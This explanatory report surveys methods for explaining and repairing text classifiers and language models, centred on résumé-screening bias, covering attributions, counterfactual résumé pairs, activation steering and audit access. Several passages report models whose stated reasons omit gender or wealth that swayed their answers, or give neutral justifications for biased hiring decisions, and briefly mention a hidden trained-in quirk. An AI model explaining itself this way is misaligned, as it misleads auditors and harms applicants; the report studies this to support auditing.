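*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that this shortcut, known as attribution patching, is equivalent to gradient times input. It therefore has the same weaknesses, including missing effects where the model's output is locally flat, so the developer should confirm the highest-scoring heads by patching them directly. Counterfactual texts and internal methods work together here, since the developer uses the text pair to define the concept and the gradient to locate it in the model.

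Speed matters when there are many predictions to explain. Atanasova and colleagues found that LIME took about 750 times as much computation as a gradient for BERT on film reviews, but only about four times as much on short sentence pairs. A developer can compute gradients for every rejected résumé and use slower methods only for the unusual ones.

Attributions are less suitable when the output results from many decisions. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho et al., 2026) tested LIME and SHAP on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The scores could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably locate what went wrong in a particular run. The paper did not test gradients, but a gradient also explains one output at a time, so the developer would first have to know which step to examine.

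### Why a high attribution does not show confounding

If "captain" has a high attribution in many résumés, and the attribution is faithful, the classifier relies on the word. Whether this is confounding bias depends on how "captain" came to be associated with the label in the training data. Captains may do better in the job, or one agency may advise its applicants to mention captaincies and also have clients who hire more readily. If both situations produced the same texts and labels, the trained classifier and its attributions would be identical, even though only the second situation involves a confounder.

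Bastings and colleagues knew that their tokens were shortcuts because they had planted them. On real data, developers need information from outside the classifier, such as which agency sent each résumé. With it, they can check whether "captain" still predicts success within each agency, and whether the classifier loses accuracy when the association between agency and label changes. An effect measured on résumé pairs also describes only the classifier, so developers still need this information about the data. But whoever writes the pairs must first specify which concept changes and what stays fixed, while the score for "captain" can mix leadership with gender.

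A low attribution does not clear a concept either. Imagine a classifier that subtracts a penalty if a résumé mentions a women's college or a women's team, and subtracts no more if it mentions both:

penalty = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

For an applicant with both cues, the gradient for each cue is zero and deleting either one leaves the penalty at 1, so the plain gradient and occlusion would both give each cue a score of zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero would give each cue 0.5, because the penalty grows along the first half of the line from the baseline to the input. Rewriting the applicant as a man removes both cues together, which eliminates the whole penalty.

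## Which explanations help a developer find and repair a fault?

Debugging a classifier involves suspecting a fault, confirming it, locating its cause and repairing it. Suppose a résumé classifier relies on the footer that one recruitment agency prints on every page. The developer must first suspect the footer, and can then confirm the fault by deleting the footer from some résumés and scoring them again. To locate the cause, the developer looks for the training texts or the parts of the network responsible. A repair has to remove the reliance on the footer without making the classifier worse at classifying résumés. Counterfactual texts, such as these edited résumés, can confirm a fault, but a developer can write them only for a concept they have already thought of.

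### Can people recognise a faulty classifier?

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people choose between two classifiers. They trained one on newsgroup posts containing misleading words such as "Posting", and the other on the same posts with many of these words removed by hand. A developer who went by held-out accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier, because the one trained on the uncleaned posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

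Participants from the paid-task site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts, with at most six words highlighted in each, and picked the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. Each condition had 100 participants. They did well with both types of explanation, but better with LIME than with a simpler method that deletes the most influential words one by one.

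The choice of posts also made a large difference. Ribeiro and colleagues' selection method, submodular pick, first gives each word j an overall importance

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is the LIME score of word j in post i. It then adds posts one at a time, always taking the post whose explanation contributes the most importance from words not yet covered. Suppose "captain", "degree" and a footer have importances of 3, 2 and 1. If two résumés' explanations contain "captain" and "degree" and a third contains only the footer, the method takes one of the first two and then the third, because the other would add nothing new. Participants chose the better classifier much more often with this selection than with random posts.

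People without training in machine learning could also improve the worse classifier. They marked words it should not use, and the researchers deleted those words and retrained it. Three rounds took each chain of participants under 11 minutes in total and removed about 200 words, after which the classifier did better on the new web pages.

These faults were easy to see, so the test in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) was harder. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained a good and a poor convolutional network on each of two tasks. For product reviews, they stopped the poor network's training early (F1 of 0.81, against 0.90 for the good network). For scientific abstracts, they trained the poor network on a few narrow topics (0.85 against 0.94). Participants saw one text at a time, with highlights on the three words or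 phrases that most influenced each network's prediction, and chose the more reasonable network. In a separate task, participants saw only the highlighted words or phrases and guessed which class the good network had predicted. A confident correct answer scored 1, a hesitant correct answer 0.5, "no preference" 0, a hesitant wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −1.

| Explanation | Better network, reviews | Better network, abstracts | Predicted class, reviews | Predicted class, abstracts |
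|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

None of the seven real methods was significantly better than random words for choosing between the review networks, though Grad-CAM-Text, which uses gradients, had the highest score. On abstracts, LRP helped somewhat when both networks had classified the text correctly, with a score of 0.24.

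Participants guessed the predicted class best when they saw LIME explanations. LIME scored 0.64 even on texts that the network had misclassified, so participants often guessed the same wrong class as the network. LIME therefore shows people what a classifier predicted, but it can also make a wrong prediction look convincing.

Differences between the two studies probably explain their results. The 2016 participants compared several posts before deciding, and the faulty classifier used words that looked out of place. An undertrained network may use much the same words as a good one, only less accurately, and three fragments from one review provide little evidence. When two explanations were of similar quality, the 2019 participants also tended to prefer the one with more highlighted text, although the amount of highlighting isn't evidence about the network.

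Most of the later evidence also comes from easy faults. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair a model. Five used the same newsgroup collection, four used simulated rather than real participants, and only two tested pre-trained language models such as BERT. The survey repeats a criticism that many of the faults were so obvious that simple text cleaning, such as removing punctuation and names, would have fixed them.

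### Faults that nobody has listed

A developer may test a classifier for the effects of gender, race and age, find them near zero, and still deploy one that relies on the agency's footer. Attributions seem to avoid this problem of the unknown confounder because they require no list of concepts.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this only on images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs). They added a signal, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. They classed a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if no signal moved more than 10%.

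Gradient methods highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when a sound model ignored it. A sound model's attributions for dog photographs scored between 0.73 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that marked only the tag, on a scale where two random images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. A highlighted footer is therefore a reason to run a counterfactual test, not proof of a fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur.

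They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible signals. SmoothGrad is a gradient method, TCAV ranks concepts, and influence functions rank training examples by how much they affected the prediction. The table gives median ratings.

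| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who did not know about the signal. That conclusion is a little harsh, because SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who feels neutral about a faulty model might still deploy it. Only participants who knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV can test only concepts that someone has supplied. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals, and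 proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

The findings may not fully carry over to text. In text, an agency's footer is similar to the hospital tag, which was one of the easier signals, and sentence length is similar to the background blur.

Faults in text models can be hard to find because they may affect very few examples. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative film review containing the word "movie" from a training set. BERT learned to associate "movie" with positive reviews, and its accuracy on test sentences with that word fell to 47.5%. Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word. A developer who reads the attributions for ten random sentences has at most a 29% chance of seeing one that contains it, and "movie" would hardly look suspicious in a single film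 review. Idahl and colleagues object that most studies avoid this problem by showing participants only the examples that contain the fault.

### Finding suspects in many texts at once

Pooling attributions over a whole dataset makes rare patterns easier to see. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) turn each text into a list with one entry per vocabulary word. They keep the scores of the five most important words, set the rest to zero, and group texts with similar lists. The developer then looks at the top words in each group instead of reading thousands of explanations.

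They tried this on 2,500 film reviews that BERT had classified as negative, using the length of the gradient as the score. In four of the five groups, the main words were ones like "terrible", "boring" and "worst". In the fifth they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", because many reviewers include a rating such as "3/10". Ratings appeared in 98% of the reviews in this group, which included half of the 245 reviews with ratings. Grouping the reviews by content, without attributions, never produced a group in which more than 16% of the reviews had ratings.

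The method depends on the quality of the attributions, and integrated gradients did poorly at finding the ratings. It works with any technique that scores words, so a developer without access to the network could use LIME. Someone must still judge whether each suspect is a fault. A rating is valid evidence of what a reviewer thought, but a classifier that relies on it may not have learned to use the rest of the review.

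A language model can also suggest possible causes of a fault. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system in which one model investigates another. The investigator reads 30 responses to the same prompt and flags unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the original names had caused the error.

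CHIVE needs only prompts and responses, so it is model-agnostic, and it requires no predefined list of concepts. However, it starts from behaviour that looks odd in individual responses. If a model selected 3% fewer men for interview, no single response would look odd, and 30 responses are far too few to measure the gap. CHIVE can therefore supplement a fixed set of résumé pairs but cannot replace it.

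### Can a language model explain its own decisions?

Asking a model why it rejected an applicant would be the easiest way to look for the cause of a fault, but its answer can omit a factor that influenced the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) checks such answers against counterfactual texts. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two invented applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, 100 times. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender.

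A more general test of faithfulness used GPT-4o to identify the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. A concept's effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the model's answers before and after the change, which is zero if the distributions are the same. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the model's explanations cite them, so it is high if the model mostly cites the concepts that influenced its answers.

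One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which of them was generally incompetent. "Undetermined" was a possible answer.

| Concept | Effect, GPT-3.5 | Cited, GPT-3.5 | Effect, GPT-4o | Cited, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

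GPT-4o scored −0.34 because its explanations always cited the tasks, which hardly mattered, and never cited wealth, which mattered most. GPT-3.5's explanations almost never mentioned wealth either, but it scored 0.72 because it gained credit for citing the tasks and leaving out the event. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's explanations mention the concept an auditor cares about.

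Wealth did not always influence the answers through a stereotype. Both GPT models almost always answered "undetermined" when the question mentioned wealth, but often named the man who had asked for help when the researchers removed it. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the models more cautious when a question mentioned a social group, and that the models' explanations also left this out.

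On 30 questions about social groups, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The uncertainty is too large to rank the three models. On the social questions, the 90% interval was 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

All three models are old, and larger ones do better on at least one test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten Llama and Qwen models could edit a text just enough to change their own prediction. Doubling a model's size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Asking the models to identify the key evidence first led to smaller edits that matched human judgment better, but it lowered the success rate, so an explanation can become more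 convincing while becoming less faithful.

A successful edit is also weak evidence about how the model made its original decision. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in a film review would change almost any model's prediction, so a model can produce a successful edit from general patterns in reviews, without any information about how it classifies them.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this possibility by training models on the measured results of CHIVE's experiments to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved greatly and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same conversation. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's results, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to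 its own reasons. Training models to give open-ended explanations worked less well, and some of the resulting explanations were specific, confident and wrong.

A model's stated reasons can still help a developer decide what to test. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) studied three language models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' own explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, while model-agnostic methods, which change the records and rerun the model, were much more trustworthy. Using the models' explanations to choose which changes to test first produced explanations of similar quality to full testing, with up to ten times less computation.

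### Locating the cause

Once a counterfactual test has confirmed a fault, the developer can look for its cause in the training data or in the network. Influence functions use a model's gradients to estimate how a prediction would change if a particular training example were removed. In a simulation described in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's 2021 survey, Koh and Liang mislabeled 10% of the training examples and used influence functions to help find them. An agency's footer is harder to find this way, because the résumés that contain it may all be labeled correctly. In the dog-breed study, people using influence functions rated the sound and faulty models the same.

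The developer can patch activations between the two versions of a résumé to locate a fault in the network. Reading activations without changing them has proved less useful. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that turn activations into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions, nor did they help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

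In earlier tests, these tools had helped investigators find a hidden peculiarity that researchers had trained into a model. Such a peculiarity often shows up in the activations as a topic that is absent from the prompt. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, and the tools described both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. One tool explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The experiment did not allow tools that alter activations, so it is not evidence against patching.

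### Repairing the model

The survey describes several ways to repair a model after people have marked a fault. In a simple model, the developer can change the parameters directly. Smith-Renner and colleagues raised a word's weight by 20% for the class that people said it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other class. The developer can change the training data of any model that can be retrained, for example by deleting misleading words, correcting labels or adding counterfactual texts. The developer can also change how the model is trained. FIND, for example, lets people switch off features inside a network before retraining the rest. It worked better on gender bias in an abusive-language detector than on less obvious faults. No study had compared these approaches across tasks and models, so the survey could not recommend one.

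Few employers can retrain a large language model, but they can instruct it not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions work. It gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender, and tried four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, and the affected models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

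A developer who had tested only the simple prompt would have found no fault to repair. Résumé pairs measure a model's behaviour under a particular prompt, so developers should test with the prompt the employer will use.

The reasoning written before each answer would not have revealed the bias, because the models gave neutral justifications for decisions that were biased on average. Removing names from résumés does not fully fix the problem, because the bias also appeared when résumés without names mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Morehouse or a mostly White university such as Emory.

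Karvonen and Marks instead changed the models' activations. For each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women, and took the difference. They divided each component of this difference by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a length of one, which gave a direction u for gender. The midpoint between the two groups along this direction is

b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

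where r₁ and r₂ are the two average activations. Whenever the model processes a résumé, the repair moves each activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v + (b − v·u) u

If the averages for men and women lie at 3 and 1 along the direction, then b, the midpoint, is 2. Activations at 3.4 and 0.7 both move to 2. Later layers can no longer use this direction to tell men from women, while the components at right angles to it stay the same. The researchers did the same for race. Moving activations to zero instead of the midpoint damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

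The repair reduced the differences in interview rates to below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all. It also reduced the bias from college names, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial texts in which race and gender were known. Performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The average acceptance rate in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8%.

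This is good evidence that an internal repair can work outside the setting used to build it. However, the real résumés all came from information technology, and each result is an average over the four instructions, so a small average could hide opposite biases. A later audit by Gao and colleagues found a bias in the same direction in several models, with smaller gaps between races, but it did not test the repair.

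The experiment also shows why a developer needs both kinds of explanation. Karvonen and Marks used the models' internals to make the repair, but they needed résumés that differed only in race or gender to find the bias and to check that it was gone. The repair removes only concepts for which someone has computed a direction, so it would not stop a model from relying on an agency's footer.

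## What does each kind require in access, computing and preparation?

Karvonen and Marks could edit the activations of Gemma and Mistral models because anyone can download the weights. They found the same bias in GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet but could not repair it this way, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not release those models' weights. The explanations a developer can use therefore depend on the access a provider gives. The other requirements are computing and preparation, such as drawing a causal graph or labelling texts.

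| Method | Access to the explained model | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, once or twice | outputs | causal graph |
| Matching | outputs | causal graph, texts with concept labels |
| Provenance-shift test | output labels | texts with a known source and correct label |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | outputs, preferably probabilities | none |
| Causal proxy | output probabilities, and weights to start from | pairs of texts that differ in one concept |
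| Attention | attention weights | none |
| Gradients | gradients | none, or a baseline for integrated gradients |
| LEACE, INLP | internal vectors, and a way to change them | concept labels |
| CausaLM | weights and training data | causal graph, concept labels |
| Influence functions | gradients and training data | none |

LIME and gradients need little preparation because they score whatever words a text contains. To measure the effect of a concept, someone first has to decide which concepts matter and how they influence each other. Gat and colleagues expect a domain expert to draw the causal graph, and they warn that with some graphs the effect cannot be calculated. This can happen when a confounder is unobserved and no other variable blocks the path through it.

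Rewriting with instructions alone needs no labelled texts. When Gat and colleagues gave ChatGPT human rewrites as worked examples, 12 were enough for all four restaurant concepts. Matching needs a pool of texts labelled for the concept under test, and training the special encoder also needs labels for the concepts in the adjustment set. A language model can supply these labels, and an encoder trained on them did about as well as one trained on human labels.

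A developer can reuse all this preparation for the next candidate model. To preserve this advantage, Gat and colleagues kept the version of their encoder with the lowest training loss. Choosing by explanation error might have given a better encoder, but measuring that error would have required access to a model being explained.

### What do commercial interfaces expose at the end of 2026?

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, does not support log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. The model also does not accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. OpenAI's interface can still return log probabilities for some models. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message indicating that they are unavailable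 for reasoning models.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to running Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, describes similar restrictions. The compatibility interface ignores requests for log probabilities and a fixed random seed. It also rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, so developers cannot lower the temperature to make those models' answers less random.

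A developer cannot use attention, gradient methods, LEACE, CausaLM or patching on models whose weights, gradients and activations are inaccessible. Repairing such models by retraining them is also becoming harder. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new users in May 2026, and from January 6, 2027, existing users will not be able to start new training jobs.

Rewriting and matching still work, but they need more runs if the model returns only answers. Gat and colleagues could explain Llama-2 chat models with one run per text, by reading the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5 as the next token. With GPT-6 Astra, a developer would have to estimate such probabilities by asking repeatedly. If a model says yes to each version of a résumé half the time, the standard error of the measured difference after n runs of each version is

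√(0.5 / n)

For a single pair of résumés, 200 runs of each version give a standard error of 0.05, which is too large to detect most of the biases that audits have found. For the average over 1,000 pairs, one run of each version gives a standard error of 0.022. Losing access to probabilities is therefore a much bigger problem for explaining one applicant's result than for ranking models. LIME has the same difficulty, because it fits its word scores to the outputs for a single text.

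Rezaee and colleagues propose an explainer that learns from a model's written answers alone. They first train a surrogate, E, on the model's prompts and responses. It gives a low score, called an energy, to sentences that belong together and a high one to mismatched sentences. They then train a second network to select the prompt sentences that influenced a chosen part of the response, by minimising

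E(selected sentences, chosen part) − E(other sentences, chosen part) + λ × (number selected)

The last term keeps the selection short. During training, its length is computed as a sum of weights between 0 and 1 so the network can learn by gradient descent. Once trained, the network no longer has to query the explained model.

Rezaee and colleagues call their method model-agnostic because it uses only text, but it needs separate training for each model, so it would be model-specific under Calderon and Reichart's definition. The method is also observational, as its inventors acknowledge, so it cannot fully rule out that a prompt sentence fits the response well without having influenced it. A hiring model that answers only yes or no would also give the surrogate very little to learn from.

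### How much computing does a comparison of five models take?

Suppose a developer wants to compare five models on 1,000 résumés and ten concept changes. The developer makes 10,000 rewrites once and uses them to test all five models. Each model scores the originals and the rewrites, for a total of 55,000 predictions.

| Method | Rewrites or trainings | Runs of the explained models |
|---|---|---|
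| Shared set, one rewrite | 10,000 rewrites | 55,000 |
| Shared set, double rewriting | 20,000 rewrites | 100,000 |
| LIME, 1,000 variants of each text | none | 5,000,000 |
| Gradient | none | 5,000, each with a backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, 20 to 300 steps | none | 100,000 to 1,500,000, each with a backward pass |
| Method fitted to each model and concept | 50 trainings | 55,000 |

These methods measure different things, so the one that needs the least computing is not necessarily the best choice. The shared set measures the effects of ten chosen changes, LIME scores every word, and CausaLM measures the effect of removing a concept. A causal proxy would need only five training runs, because one proxy can learn all ten changes, but the developer would also need pairs of texts to train it on.

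LIME costs the most on commercial models. If each prediction takes 500 input tokens and input for all five models costs $2 per million tokens, as it did for GPT-6 Sol at its release in September 2026, the input would cost $55 for the shared set and up to $5,000 for LIME. The LIME figure would be lower in practice because its variants have words missing. The models' answers would add to both costs.

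Rewriting is also cheap. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or roughly 0.12 cents per rewrite. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at batch prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At that rate, 10,000 rewrites of similar length would cost about $12. OpenAI charged $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna when it came out in September 2026, so the same number of tokens would now cost about a tenth as much. Reasoning may use additional tokens, and a developer would have to check the quality of Luna's rewrites. The labor of drawing the graph and reading the rewrites will probably cost far more than the computing.

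Matching is much faster than generation. Gat and colleagues measured how long each method took to explain texts of 50 tokens:

| Method | One text | 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 2.45 seconds | 245 seconds |
| T5 trained on human rewrites | 0.84 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.86 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.03 seconds | 0.27 seconds |

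Matching is reported to be up to 1,000 times faster than ChatGPT. That figure is for 100 texts, which matching processes together, while the ChatGPT time is the time for one text multiplied by 100. Sending many ChatGPT requests at once would narrow the gap. For a single text, matching is about 80 times faster. Neither figure includes the time to train the encoder or to generate the ChatGPT rewrites it learned from.

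Averaging over more texts adds little time with either method. Ten ChatGPT rewrites of each text took 295 seconds, compared with 245 for one, and ten matches took no longer than one. Matching also didn't slow down when the pool grew from 250 texts to 1,000.

Speed matters if applicants expect an explanation while they wait, but it matters less for comparing models because the developer makes the rewrites only once. At ChatGPT's measured speed, 10,000 rewrites of such short texts would take just under seven hours, even if the developer requested them one at a time.

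### Who uses which methods?

Calderon and Reichart searched for papers on explaining text models and found 14,676. Their labelling model classified 2,009 of these as relevant, dating from 2015 to 2024. One of the two researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with more than 90% of the model's labels for each property.

Model-agnostic methods were somewhat more common outside NLP (19.9% of papers) than within it (15.4%). The share was 23.3% in healthcare but 7.4% in neuroscience, where researchers often compare a model's internal representations with brain activity. The following table gives the percentage of papers from 2023 and 2024 that used each of six kinds of method.

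| Method | NLP, no large language model | NLP, large language model | Other fields, no large language model | Other fields, large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions other than LIME and SHAP | 37.4 | 19.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 10.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Diagnostic sets | 3.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Counterfactuals | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
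| Natural language explanations | 10.9 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 48.7 |

Few researchers in any group used counterfactuals. Causal methods of all kinds accounted for 5.2% of NLP papers and 1.9% of papers in other fields. Calderon and Reichart think that researchers outside NLP often choose LIME and SHAP because both come in familiar, well-documented software packages. Ease of use would also explain why nearly half of the papers that applied large language models in other fields used the model's own explanation, which requires only a prompt.

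Calderon and Reichart's survey counts a model's explanation of its own answer as model-specific, although anyone who can prompt the model can get one. The large share of model-specific methods in the survey therefore does not mean that most researchers need access to a model's internals. The survey also describes published research up to 2024, and companies may choose or debug models differently.

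### Do auditors need more than outputs?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors who see only a system's outputs cannot examine it thoroughly. With access to weights, activations and gradients, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to reveal hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. This would let auditors examine how the developer built the system and design more targeted tests.

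Access to a model's outputs may be enough to answer a narrow question. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a model performs equally well for two groups does not need to know what caused each decision. Calderon and Reichart expect regulators to prefer model-agnostic methods, such as using a fixed pool of counterfactual texts to check whether a model meets a required standard.

If an auditor publishes the résumé pairs, prompt and scoring rule for an output-only test, outsiders with ordinary accounts, such as journalists or rival companies, can also repeat it without the provider's permission. The provider could train a later model on the published pairs, so the auditor may want to keep some pairs private.

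Such tests can be repeated only while the model is available. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Outsiders will then be unable to check earlier audits of these models through the standard interface. The shutdown includes the version of GPT-4o that rewrote texts for Reber and colleagues, so it is worth saving the rewrites as well as the instructions. The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI replaced the one it offers as "chat-latest" in August, October and November 2026. An auditor with a copy of the weights could rerun the same model years later, so access to internals can make an audit easier to repeat.

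Neither kind of access protects against a dishonest provider, since a developer can make explanations of either kind misleading.

For confounding bias, Casper and colleagues' strongest argument is that auditors need information about training. An auditor can tell from outputs and weights that a model favours men but, as with the word "captain", not whether a confounder is the reason. To find out, the auditor needs to know which agency supplied each training résumé.
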